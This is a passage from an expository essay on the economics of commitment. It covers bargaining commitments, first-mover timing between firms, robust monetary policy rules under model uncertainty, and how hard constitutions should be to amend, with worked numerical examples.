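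The farmers can't count on staying ignorant, because each has a private reason to find out. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims to corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. If just one person learns that conditions will be good, they can sell their bad-year claims for 40 and use the proceeds to buy 133 more units of good-year corn. All of this gain comes from other people, since there is no more corn than before. Hirshleifer concludes that people may spend real resources discovering things that are useless to the community, and that after placing their bets they will want to publish what they know.

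An early agreement also has to hold after the farmers learn who was lucky. The lucky farmer gains 2.93 in utility by keeping all 100. If the farmers face the same gamble every year and a breach ends their sharing for good, the lucky one then loses 2.07 a year on average. Keeping the agreement is better only if the farmer weights each year's utility at least 0.59 times as much as the previous year's. Farmers who will meet only once need a court to enforce the agreement. Drafters of a constitution have a similar reason to settle its terms before anyone knows whom those terms will favour.

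### Bargaining with one's hands tied

Unlike a saver's locked account, a commitment meant to influence other people works only if they know about it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all has to accept that price. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility without influencing the seller.

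The bet also has to be hard to undo. The seller could offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third person with nothing. Schelling suggests that betting with many people would make the release too expensive to buy. In practice, negotiators commit themselves by other means. Before wage talks, union officials may persuade their members that the firm can easily pay $2, so that the officials would lose their jobs if they came back with $1.60. American diplomats gain a firm position when Congress has fixed the terms by law and won't meet again in time to change them.

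If both sides can bind themselves completely and each knows the lowest terms the other would accept, whoever makes the first firm offer gets the whole gain from the deal. When the other side's limits are unknown, the buyer has a reason to wait. Suppose the buyer values the good at $20,000, and the seller's lowest price is equally likely to be $15,000 or $18,000. A buyer who must commit now does best to bind himself to $15,000, which gives him an even chance of gaining $5,000, or $2,500 on average. A buyer who first learns the seller's lowest price gains either $5,000 or $2,000, or $3,500 on average. But if the seller meanwhile commits to a price just below $20,000, the buyer gains almost nothing. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

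### Two firms and an uncertain market

The same conflict between gaining information and moving first arises when two firms choose how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and their product sells at a price of A − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' outputs. Demand, A, has mean 12 and variance v. Each firm can commit to an output before anyone knows A, or wait until A is known.

If firm 1 commits to q₁ and firm 2 waits, firm 2 sees both A and q₁ and maximises its profit by producing (A − q₁)/2. The price is then also (A − q₁)/2, so firm 1 expects a profit of q₁(12 − q₁)/2. This profit is highest when q₁ is 6, where it equals 18. Firm 1 gains because its large output leads firm 2 to produce less. Economists call firm 1 a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such markets in 1934.

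If both firms wait, each produces A/3 and earns A²/9. The average of A² is 144 + v, so each firm expects 16 + v/9. The variance raises profits because the firms can produce more when demand is strong. So committing against a rival that waits is better only if v is below 18. If demand is equally likely to be a fixed amount above or below its average, that amount must be less than about 4.2, roughly a third of the average.

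A firm that waits while its rival commits expects a profit of 9 + v/4. If both commit and each knows the other is committing, each produces 4 and expects 16. The table gives each firm's expected profit.

| Variance of demand | Commit, rival waits | Both wait | Wait, rival commits | Both commit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 16 | 9 | 16 | Both commit |
| 9 | 18 | 17 | 11.25 | 16 | Both commit |
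| 25 | 18 | 18.78 | 15.25 | 16 | Both commit or both wait |
| 36 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 16 | Both wait |

With a variance of 9, each firm does better by committing, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both waited. When both commit, neither becomes the leader and both lose the chance to respond to demand. With a variance between 18 and 28, each firm wants to match the other, so a firm that fears an early move by its rival will move early too. Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, found the same general pattern, in which similar firms both commit when uncertainty is low and both wait when it is high. In their model, a firm may become the leader if it knows much more about demand than its rival.

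### Who dares to move first

Spencer and Brander assume that a firm moving early knows when its rival will move. Without that knowledge, both firms may commit to the leader's output of 6. If demand is 12, the price then falls to zero and neither earns anything. Even when demand is certain, a firm should commit to 6 only if it thinks there is less than a 2 in 11 chance that its rival will do the same. Waiting earns it 16 if the rival also waits and 9 if the rival commits.

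In 1990 Hamilton and Slutsky studied a game in which each firm chooses its output either early or late, without knowing whether the other is moving early. They found two plausible outcomes, each with one leader and one follower, but could not say which firm would lead. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, argue that the firm with lower costs will lead. They use a criterion called risk dominance, which selects the outcome that is less risky for players who don't know which of the two to expect.

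Suppose demand is 12, firm 1 has a cost of 1 per unit and firm 2 has none. Firm 1 would earn 1.39 more by leading than if both firms waited, and firm 2 would earn 2.35 more. If both committed to their leader's outputs, firm 1 would make a loss of 2.50 and firm 2 would earn 3.25. Firm 2 is therefore willing to commit if the chance of a clash is below 21 per cent, and firm 1 only if it is below 16 per cent.

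This prediction depends on how many chances the firms have to commit. If they have two, the low-cost firm can safely skip the first because it expects to lead at the second. The high-cost firm knows this and commits at the first. With three chances, the low-cost firm leads again. Van Damme and Hurkens regard this as a sign that opportunities to commit should not be modeled as a few fixed dates. The theory gives better reasons to expect that one firm will lead than to predict which one.

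Differences between firms sometimes make the prediction firmer. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a model by Sadanand and Sadanand in which one large firm faces many small ones. The large firm commits, while the small firms stay flexible because each is too small to influence the market and so gains nothing by committing. In a model by Mailath, only a firm that already knows the state of demand can move early, and it does so even when it would earn more on average by choosing at the same time as its rival. In Maggi's 1996 model of entry into a new market, even identical firms can end up with one committing and the other waiting.

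Moving first can be a disadvantage. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a player who visibly commits first loses. When firms compete on price, the follower can free-ride on the leader's price. Van Damme and Hurkens find that the low-cost firm still leads, but if the difference in costs is small, the high-cost firm earns more by following. In *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership*, Schmidt, Karp and Streekstra (2025) find that waiting for the rival's platform has a similar advantage in a two-candidate election. In their model the stronger candidate announces first, with a platform closer to existing policy. A planner in such a position loses nothing by letting others commit first.

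Moving early can also lock both sides into a bad outcome. Suppose two firms earn 2 each if both adopt technical standard X, 1 each if both adopt Y, and nothing if they differ. If only one firm moved first, it would choose X. But if each expects the other to commit to Y immediately, neither gains by committing to X. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, show that several standard tests of whether an equilibrium is reasonable don't rule out this outcome, although tests based on how behaviour might adapt over time do.

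### Deadlock

Schelling saw that both bargainers might commit. If they negotiate by letter and each offer becomes binding on signature, a buyer may sign an offer of $16,000 for a house while the seller's signed demand for $19,000 is in the post. The house then stays unsold, although both would have preferred a sale at any price between the two. A party who can't receive messages may have an advantage, because the other party's commitment can't deter them. If the other party knows this, only that party's restraint can prevent the deadlock.

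In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, rational bargainers may take this risk because each commits before learning how costly it will be to back down, hoping the other will find it harder to hold out. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) report in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that in models where everyone knows the cost of backing down, the parties typically reach agreement and commitment affects only how they divide the gains.

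Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found that commitments that sometimes fail can make conflict unavoidable. Suppose two people have 100 to divide. Each can try to commit to taking all of it, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. They split the money equally if neither is committed, and get nothing if both are. Against a rival who makes no attempt, trying raises a person's average payoff from 50 to 50 + 50s. Against a rival who tries, it raises the average from 50(1 − s) to 50(1 − s²). If an attempt costs little, trying is better in both cases, so both try and end in deadlock with probability s².

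If attempts to commit succeed half the time, the chance of deadlock is 25 per cent and each person expects 37.5. If they succeed nine times in ten, the chance is 81 per cent and each expects 9.5. Better commitment devices therefore leave both people worse off, until the devices become perfect. Then a person who is sure that the other will commit has no reason to try if trying has even a small cost, so one side may take everything without conflict. Another outcome is also possible with perfect devices, in which the risk of conflict is high. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea note that the result for imperfect devices assumes people can attempt to commit only before negotiations begin.

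Laboratory evidence is less discouraging. Chlaß and Miettinen asked pairs of people to divide 12 euros. The proposer made a single offer, and the responder set the lowest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. If both care only about money, theory predicts that the proposer takes all 12. If the responder can commit to a minimum beforehand, theory predicts that they demand 10. When both can commit at the same time, the proposer should still not commit, because they do better by seeing the responder's demand and matching it.

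Responders who could commit asked for about half, and were less aggressive than proposers in the ordinary game. When both could commit, proposers also did so, and both sides chose demands close to an equal split. In the later rounds, almost every pair that could commit reached agreement, while pairs that couldn't still lost a significant amount through rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which proposers conceded more to credible commitments, but responders didn't adjust their own commitments when they learned of the proposer's.

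These results suggest that people often use commitment to secure a fair share rather than the largest possible one. An equal split of 12 euros is an obvious agreement for both sides, but many disputes have no obvious agreement. Commitments in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment also never failed, so the experiment did not test the case in which Ellingsen and Miettinen's theory predicts unavoidable conflict.

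## Rules that must work when the model is wrong

A planner who commits early, whether to share a risk or to get ahead of a rival, has to rely on the model it has at the time. Economists have studied how to commit when the model is doubtful mostly for central banks, which have to act on models they know are rough.

### When the effect of policy is uncertain

In 1967 William Brainard analysed a policymaker who knows the probabilities but is unsure how strongly its own actions work. Suppose inflation is heading for 1 point above target. Raising interest rates by one unit lowers it by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the bank raises rates by r units and wants to minimise the expected square of its miss, its loss is

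(1 − r)² + 0.25r².

The first term is the average miss. The second is uncertainty that the bank itself creates, because the effect of a larger move is harder to predict. A full response (r = 1) removes the average miss but leaves a loss of 0.25. The best response is r = 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

In general, the bank should make a fraction 1/(1 + v²) of the response it would make under certainty, where v is the standard deviation of the policy's effect on inflation divided by the mean effect. The fraction is 99 per cent when v = 0.1 and 50 per cent when v = 1. According to *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy 2010), doubt about other influences on inflation gives no reason for caution, because it adds the same amount to the loss whatever the bank does.

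A weaker first response need not mean less tightening overall. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, studies a model in which inflation can stay high until policy brings it down. With v = 0.5, the central bank raises the real interest rate by 80 per cent of the certainty response in the first period, 16 per cent in the second and 3 per cent in the third, which add up to about the full response.

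Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, finds that when a central bank is unsure how long inflation lasts, it may do best to respond more strongly than it would under certainty, although uncertainty about other parameters still weakens the response. The further inflation is from target now, the harder next year's inflation is to predict, so the bank reduces its own uncertainty by bringing inflation back sooner.

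Barlevy gives a simple version. A disturbance carries over from one period to the next at a rate ρ, and the bank must choose a fixed response to last period's disturbance without learning ρ. Suppose ρ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. A response of 0.7, the average, is wrong by 0.2 in both cases. But disturbances tend to be larger when ρ is 0.9. As a multiple of the variance of new disturbances, the error adds 0.21 to the loss when ρ is 0.9 and 0.05 when ρ is 0.5. The response with the lowest expected loss is 0.82.

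This result is less general than Brainard's. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, notes that Söderström's bank responds more strongly only if it also cares about output, because a bank that cares only about inflation already aims to hit its target as soon as it can. Pinkwart also shows that if the uncertain persistence applies to the whole inflation rate instead of its distance from a positive target, even an inflation-only bank should keep interest rates higher than under certainty. In a model of the euro area, *Optimal discretionary policy and uncertainty about inflation persistence* likewise finds that a stronger response may be best, depending on the bank's objective.

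Central banks faced this question in 2021, when the Federal Reserve expected inflation to fall back on its own. Brainard's argument supported small steps, while Söderström's supported acting early in case the forecast was wrong. In August 2022, Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank took the second position and argued for determination over caution. Bernanke's 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting recommended publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast. Later that year the Bank's policy committee began to discuss three cases for how quickly the persistence of inflation might fade.

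### Planning against the worst nearby model

Often the planner can't put probabilities on its own errors. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, start from a single model that the planner thinks is roughly right, and surround it with others that might be true instead. The planner then chooses the rule c that solves

max over c, min over q, of E_q[U(c)] + θR(q).

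Here q is a rival model, E_q[U(c)] is the rule's expected discounted utility if q is true, R(q) is the distance of q from the planner's own model, and θ sets the penalty on distant models. Alternatively, the planner can drop the penalty and consider only models with R(q) ≤ η. A lower θ or a higher η means the planner trusts their own model less. Hansen and colleagues describe the minimisation as the work of a malevolent opponent who picks the most damaging model for each rule.

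The distance R is relative entropy, which is the average, if q is true, of the logarithm of the ratio of q's probabilities to those in the planner's model. The earlier rule, worth 10 in good years and −6 in bad ones, is worth 2 on average in the planner's model, where the two are equally likely. A rival model with a 60 per cent chance of a bad year is at a distance of 0.020 and makes the rule worth 0.4. One with a 65 per cent chance is at a distance of 0.046 and makes it worth −0.4. A planner with η = 0.020 therefore adopts the rule, and one with η = 0.046 does not.

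Hansen and colleagues restrict the rivals to models that are hard to tell from the planner's own with limited data. In the example, suppose a statistical test picks whichever of two models makes the past record more likely. With 20 years of records, it would choose wrongly between a 50 and a 65 per cent chance about a quarter of the time. With 100 years, it would do so about 6 per cent of the time, or about 16 per cent if the two chances were 50 and 60 per cent. If the planner takes a rival seriously only when the test would fail at least one time in five, it should reject the rule with 20 years of records and adopt it with 100.

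Hansen and colleagues show that this kind of doubt does not itself create time inconsistency in their framework. The planner reaches the same robust rule whether the planner fixes the whole plan at the outset or works it out step by step. The planner also behaves like an ordinary planner with a single, more pessimistic model, such as one with a 60 per cent chance of a bad year.

A planner may have several models and suspect that all of them are wrong. The reservoir council, for example, might have two engineers' estimates of how fast the reservoir refills. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification (2020)* distinguishes such models, which the planner has reasons to propose, from unstructured models, which serve only as protection. The penalty on an unstructured model depends on its distance from the set of proposed models. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model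 misspecification*, draw the same distinction and warn that one standard way of enlarging the set of models can leave the planner with a degenerate problem.

### Whether the worst case should decide

Lars Svensson objected that very unlikely models can determine the policy. Barlevy answers that a planner without probabilities has no basis for calling the worst case unlikely. He adds that a rule that is best in the worst case is usually close to best in similar cases.

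But Barlevy also gives an example that supports the critics. Suppose the bank wants to offset a shock of 1 and knows only that one unit of policy has an effect somewhere between 0.01 and 2. The robust response is 0.995, and its largest possible loss is 0.98. If the lowest possible effect is −0.01 instead, the robust response is to do nothing, with a loss of 1, because a response of 0.995 could now produce a loss of up to 1.02. To avoid that extra 0.02, the bank accepts a loss of 1 even if the effect turns out to be 1, when a response of 0.995 would have removed nearly all of the shock.

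Leonard Savage proposed instead to minimise the largest regret, the shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight. If the rule is worth either 10 or −6 and there are no probabilities to weigh them by, a planner who looks only at the worst case refuses it, because −6 is worse than the 0 from refusing. A planner who minimises regret adopts it, because the largest regret is 6 from adopting and 10 from refusing.

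In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims argues that policymakers should put subjective probabilities on their doubts and minimise expected loss. Someone who always plans for the worst case can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims would still calculate the robust rule to discover beliefs the planner might hold on reflection. Barlevy considers the choice between the two approaches a matter of taste.

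Sims's other objection matters more in practice. A planner who guards against every model close to its own is still unprotected if its model is far from the truth. The applications Sims reviewed in 2001 considered small errors in a model's coefficients but took much larger matters for granted. All of them ignored that interest rates could hardly fall below zero, which he thought might let deflation run out of control. The Federal Reserve's rate fell almost to zero seven years later.

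Which disaster a policy guards against also matters. *Robust Policy Strategies (2021)* notes that planning for the worst case in the pandemic could have justified a massive monetary and fiscal response. Such a response protects against economic collapse, but it increases the danger if the worst case turns out to be inflation.

### Rules tested in rival models

Another approach is to write down several quite different models and see how a rule performs in each. Bennett McCallum wanted a monetary rule that would work tolerably in all the leading models. White explains in *The Theory of Monetary Institutions* that Friedman's rule of constant money growth depended on a forecast. Friedman assumed that real output would grow by 3 per cent a year and that the velocity of money, the rate at which it changes hands, would fall by 1 per cent. Money growth of 4 per cent would then keep prices stable.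 McCallum calculated that velocity actually rose by 2.5 per cent a year between 1954 and 1986, so the rule would have produced inflation of 4 + 2.5 − 3 = 3.5 per cent. White adds that velocity would have risen less if the Federal Reserve had followed the rule, because inflation drove much of the rise. McCallum's own rule adjusts money growth as velocity changes, so one bad forecast does not cause permanent inflation.

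In 1999 Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams tested interest-rate rules in four models of the US economy. They found the best rule of each type in one model and then tried it in the other three. A simple rule, in which the change in the interest rate responds to inflation and the output gap, did almost as well as more complicated rules in the model it was designed for and came close to the best results in the others. The complicated rules typically did poorly in the other models, because their extra terms were tuned to features of the original model.

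All four models assumed that people form their expectations rationally. Levin and Williams (2003) compared models that differ on this assumption and found that a rule designed for a forward-looking economy can perform disastrously in a backward-looking one. They found rules that worked reasonably well in all their models if the central bank put substantial weight on both inflation and output. Williams and John Taylor later concluded from a survey of such tests that simple rules are more robust than fully optimal ones.

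The New Keynesian example from earlier, with a single cost shock of 1, shows how a rule can fit one model too closely. Suppose the bank follows π = −(x − φx₋₁), where φ is the weight on last quarter's output gap. Setting φ = 0 gives the formula for discretion, and φ = 1 gives the timeless rule, which relies on promises. The second column gives the losses when firms always expect zero inflation next quarter, whatever the bank has promised.

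| Weight φ | Loss if firms look ahead | Loss if firms ignore promises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

If firms ignore promises, a bank that uses the timeless rule prolongs the slump without any benefit. A weight of 0.5 gives about three-quarters of the rule's gain when firms look ahead and a fifth of its harm when they don't. As with Rogoff's slightly stricter banker, a small departure from the best rule does little harm, so the bank can protect itself in case another model is correct.

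In 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to make up for low inflation, a policy that suited an economy in which interest rates were often stuck near zero. In August 2025 it dropped the promise, stopped describing the near-zero limit on interest rates as a defining feature of the economy, and stated that its strategy should work across a broad range of economic conditions. The European Central Bank's strategy statement of June 2025 provides for forceful or persistent action against large, sustained misses of its inflation target in either direction.

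### Rules that leave out the shock

A central bank that trusts its model of the economy may still not know what kinds of shock to expect. In *How Forward-Looking is Optimal Monetary Policy?*, Giannoni and Woodford argue that a rule with a separate clause for every possible shock would be impractical, and that no central bank would commit to a rule that is best only for a few typical shocks. They look for a rule that is optimal whatever the statistical pattern of the shocks.

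To find one, they combine the conditions that the best plan must satisfy into a relation between variables that the bank can observe, so that the shocks drop out. The timeless rule, π = −(x − x₋₁) in the example, has this property. After the unexpected cost shock in the earlier example, it gave an output gap of −0.38. If the bank and the firms learn of the same shock a quarter in advance, firms start to raise prices at once, and under the same rule the bank lowers the gap to −0.15 before the shock arrives. Under a rule that applied only once costs had risen, the bank would not respond early.

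When the bank also wants to avoid large movements in interest rates, Giannoni and Woodford's rule for the interest rate i is

i = (1 − 1.15)i* + 1.15i₋₁ + 1.01Δi₋₁ + 0.64π + 0.33Δx/4,

where i* is the bank's preferred interest rate and Δ means the change from the previous quarter. An estimate of the Federal Reserve's actual behaviour under Alan Greenspan gives weights of 0.73 on last quarter's rate, 0.43 on its last change and 0.42 on inflation, so the Fed reacted to its own past decisions in the same direction but less strongly.

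The rule protects the bank only against surprises about shocks, since its weights depend on the model's structure. With a weight of 1.15 on last quarter's interest rate, rates would keep rising without limit unless inflation later fell below its long-run average. In the model, inflation always does fall below that average, because people look ahead. Levin and Williams's tests suggest that a bank that doubts this should be wary of such a rule.

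### Situations nobody wrote down

Some surprises are so far outside the planner's model that no formula covers them, and writing more clauses is expensive. In 2002 Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi modelled contracts in which every description of a circumstance or an action adds to the cost of writing the contract. The parties may leave an action unspecified, which gives discretion, or specify an action that does not depend on circumstances, which makes the contract rigid.

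The reservoir council could write "release 2 if August is wet, otherwise 6", which contains three descriptions, or "release 4", which contains one, or it could leave the release to discretion. Suppose each description adds w to the loss. If residents will press for 3 extra units, the total loss is 3w under the contingent rule, 4 + w under the fixed release, and 9 under discretion. The contingent rule is best if w is below 2, the fixed release if w is between 2 and 5, and discretion if w is above 5. If residents will press for only 1 extra unit, the loss under discretion is 1, so the council should write the contingent rule only if w is below a third, and should never write the fixed one. A rigid clause is therefore worth writing only when the later temptation is strong and each description adds a lot to the loss.

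Suppose that a wildfire nobody foresaw when writing the rules requires a release of 20 units. The fixed rule then has a loss of 256, and the contingent rule has a loss of 196 because the fire falls under "otherwise". Discretion under strong pressure still has a loss of 9. Leaving aside the cost of writing the rules, a 2 per cent chance of such an event each year is enough to make discretion better than the fixed release, and a chance of about 5 per cent makes it better than the contingent rule too, moving it from last place to first.

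The council could add a clause that lets it set any release in an emergency. One clause covers every kind of emergency, but someone has to decide what counts as one. If the council decides, it can declare an emergency every August and is back to discretion. An outside judge could recognise a wildfire without having foreseen it, but nobody could check a claim about how dry the soil is. The clause therefore works best for surprises that are obvious once they happen. If nobody else can verify them, the council has to face a penalty for using the clause, as in Flood and Isard's arrangement, and must set that penalty without knowing how bad the surprises will be.

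## Constitutions and how hard they should be to amend

The reservoir council could decide who may change its rules and how many of them have to agree, instead of trying to foresee every emergency. Constitutions work this way. They limit what later governments may do, and most need more votes to amend than an ordinary law needs to pass. Economists and lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than it was to adopt.

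The people who write a constitution do not know which side they will be on in most later disputes, so, like the farmers before the forecast, they may accept terms that some of them would refuse later.

### The best majority

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, ask what voting rule a self-interested person would choose at this early stage. She expects two kinds of loss. The first is the harm from decisions that others take against her wishes, which is greatest if anyone can act for the whole group. For example, if any resident of a town may order repairs to their own street and all taxpayers share the bill, everyone orders too many. The harm shrinks as more people have to agree, and it disappears under unanimity, because she can veto whatever hurts her.

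The other cost is the effort of reaching agreement, which rises steeply near unanimity. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, explains that a simple majority can replace any member who demands too much with someone from the minority. When everyone has to agree, no one can be replaced, so each person can hold out for the whole gain.

The best rule minimises the sum of a citizen's expected losses from being outvoted and from bargaining. Suppose these losses are 100(1 − m) and 4m/(1 − m), respectively, when a share m of the group has to agree.

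| Required majority | Harm from being outvoted | Cost of agreeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| 67% | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| 90% | 10 | 36 | 46 |
| 95% | 5 | 76 | 81 |

If we write h for the 100 and d for the 4, the best majority is 1 − √(d/h), which is 80 per cent here. If being outvoted does more harm, as when the state can confiscate property, h might be 400 and the best majority 90 per cent. For routine business h might be 16, which makes a simple majority best. Buchanan and Tullock therefore think it rational to have a constitution, by which they mean more than one rule for making decisions.

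They see nothing special about a simple majority, and write that 51 per cent does not seem much better than 49. In the example, a simple majority is best only if h is exactly four times d. But if a measure needs less than half the votes, one group can pass it and another can repeal it the next day, a defect that the two costs leave out.

The argument also depends on people not knowing their future role. A group that expects to be a permanent minority of 30 per cent will want a threshold above 70 per cent, while the permanent majority will want 50. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting blocs, with one of them already dominant. They also simply assume that people choose the rule for choosing rules by unanimity.

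### Paying the losers

A unanimity rule would be less of an obstacle if the winners could compensate the losers. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke damages nearby houses. If the damage exceeds the cost of a filter, the homeowners can pay for the filter and everyone can agree. If such deals cost nothing to arrange, a rational person would always choose unanimity.

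Aghion and Bolton's *Incomplete Social Contracts* (2003) shows that some form of majority voting is generally better if compensation wastes resources. Suppose a worthwhile reform gives two-thirds of the people 10 each and takes 8 each from the rest, while a harmful one gives the same two-thirds only 1 each and also takes 8 each from the rest. The winners must pay 12 for every 8 that reaches a loser, and they compensate just enough people to win the vote. The table shows the average gain per person.

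| Rule | Worthwhile reform | Harmful reform | Average if equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Three-quarters | 3.67 | 0 (fails) | 1.83 |
| Unanimity | 2.67 | 0 (fails) | 1.33 |

A three-quarters threshold blocks the harmful reform, because the winners gain too little to buy the extra votes, and it wastes less on compensation than unanimity does. Simple majority is best only if more than about 86 per cent of reforms are worthwhile. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, the best rule balances minority protection against flexibility.

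The threshold also affects what people do before the vote. People can invest to benefit from a future project, for example by preparing their land for a planned railway. Harstad (2003) argues that they invest too little if the required majority is large, because they will have to share much of the gain with those who lose from the project.

### Voting on the voting rule

A constitution lasts only if the people who can change it prefer to leave it alone. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) call a voting rule self-stable if voters using it would not vote to replace it. In their model, each voter knows only the probability that he or she will support a particular change when choosing a rule, and wants the rule most likely to produce the outcome he or she will favour.

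Suppose a committee has three reformers, each with a 60 per cent chance of supporting the next proposal, and two conservatives, each with a 10 per cent chance. The table gives each member's chance of getting the outcome they want.

| Votes needed to pass a change | Each reformer | Each conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 39% |
| 3 | 64% | 73% |
| 4 | 44% | 91% |
| 5 | 40% | 90% |

If a three-vote rule also governs its own amendment, it does not survive, because the three reformers can lower the threshold to two. But then the two conservatives have enough votes to raise it to four, and the reformers can't reverse this. Reformers who saw this coming would leave the rule at three, but self-stability depends by definition only on the next vote.

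The committee can avoid the problem by requiring three votes for ordinary business and four for changing the rule. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has a self-stable constitution with two separate thresholds, while many have none with a single threshold. Some pairs of thresholds still fail, and even a simple majority for laws with two-thirds for amendments can do so. California did the opposite of the committee, requiring two-thirds of the vote for local school bonds but only a simple majority to change that requirement. In 2000 voters lowered it to 55 per cent, with 53.4 per cent in favour.

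Age can also lead voters to choose a threshold above one-half. In 2004 Matthias Messner and Mattias Polborn modelled reforms that cost money now and pay off later, which older people are less likely to support. Voters choose the rule for future reforms knowing that they will be older when it applies. Suppose that voters' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, everyone dies at 80, and the rule will apply in ten years. Those over 70 have no stake in it. The middle voter among the rest is 45 now and, at 55, will want only reforms that pay off within 25 years. Voters under 55 will also support such reforms, and they make up 58 per cent of the electorate, so the 45-year-old wants a threshold of 58 per cent.

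A high threshold does not always delay change, however. In *The option to wait in collective decisions*, Messner and Polborn (2008) study an irreversible project whose value to each voter becomes clear only later, and find that voters may be more willing to approve it early under a supermajority rule. Suppose the project will turn out to be worth 6 or −3 to each of three voters, independently and with equal probability. Approving it now is worth 1.5 to each voter on average. If they wait until next year, when they will know their values, and two votes are enough to approve it, the average rises to 1.88, so everybody waits. If next year's vote has to be unanimous, the project will probably be rejected and waiting is worth only 0.75, so all three approve it now.

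Another argument for supermajorities is that simple majority voting can produce cycles. Caplin and Nalebuff point out in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) that cycles are possible with any threshold below 100 per cent. For example, ten voters may rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting one option further along than the previous voter. Nine voters then prefer the first option to the second, nine prefer the second to the third, and so on, until nine prefer the tenth to the first.

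They show that a 64 per cent rule prevents such cycles if voters are similar enough. Voters must judge options in a suitably regular way, such as by distance from their ideal, and their ideals must form a single cluster that is densest near its centre. Then no option can win 64 per cent against the average of everyone's ideals. The required majority is 56 per cent if options differ in two respects, and it approaches 63.2 per cent as the number of respects grows. A polarised society does not meet these conditions, so the result can't justify a two-thirds rule there.

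### Whether constitutions should expire

All these rules leave the old text in force if nobody can gather enough votes to change it. Thomas Jefferson wanted the opposite default. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that one generation has no right to bind the next. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that period.

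Jefferson anticipated the reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He thought repeal was much harder than letting a law lapse, because legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them, and every proposal has to overcome several checks.

Madison replied in February 1790 that a government that ended on a fixed date might leave a gap before its successor took over. He thought frequent revision would also encourage factions and deprive the government of the respect that comes with age. He expected property to lose value as the end of each term approached. For example, a mill that costs 50 and earns 10 a year takes five years to pay for itself, so an investor would not build one with four years left in the term if he doubted that the law protecting it would be renewed.

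Madison also argued that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that their heirs may fairly pay for both. The debts from the American Revolution were one example. He held that people who could change a law but did not had tacitly agreed to it. Without tacit agreement, he said, even majority rule would not bind newcomers until every one of them had consented. But the argument from tacit agreement is convincing only if change is reasonably easy. If an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the people, a constitution can survive even when 60 per cent want to change it.

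### What entrenchment costs

An entrenched rule may become outdated because a small minority can block changes to it. In the United States, three-quarters of the states have to ratify an amendment, so the thirteen least populous can block it. Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* reports that Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2 per cent of the population could prevent an amendment. He thought amending the Constitution should be hard, "but not that hard."

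People whose votes are essential can also sell them. Some American towns have a protest rule under which 20 per cent of nearby owners can object to a change in how a landowner may use a property. Buchanan and Tullock note that needing the agreement of only 80 per cent of the owners is much easier than needing all of them, because no single owner can then demand most of the gain.

If formal amendment is too hard, constitutions change in other ways. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* reports that many scholars of American law believe new constitutional principles, some of them sharp breaks with earlier understanding, can become entrenched without any amendment. Courts can update an old text this way, but voters lose the say they would have had on an amendment. The high threshold for amendment then protects the rule's wording better than its content.

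People may also discard the whole constitution. John Locke's Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, written in 1669, were meant to be permanent and unamendable but did not last, as the legal scholar Richard Albert recalls in *Made to Be Broken*, an interview in The Sun.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that only half of constitutions worldwide last more than 19 years, which is also Jefferson's figure. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gives a mean of 17 years since 1789. Albert cites an average of 43 years for democracies from the same research. According to The Local, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached 100 years.

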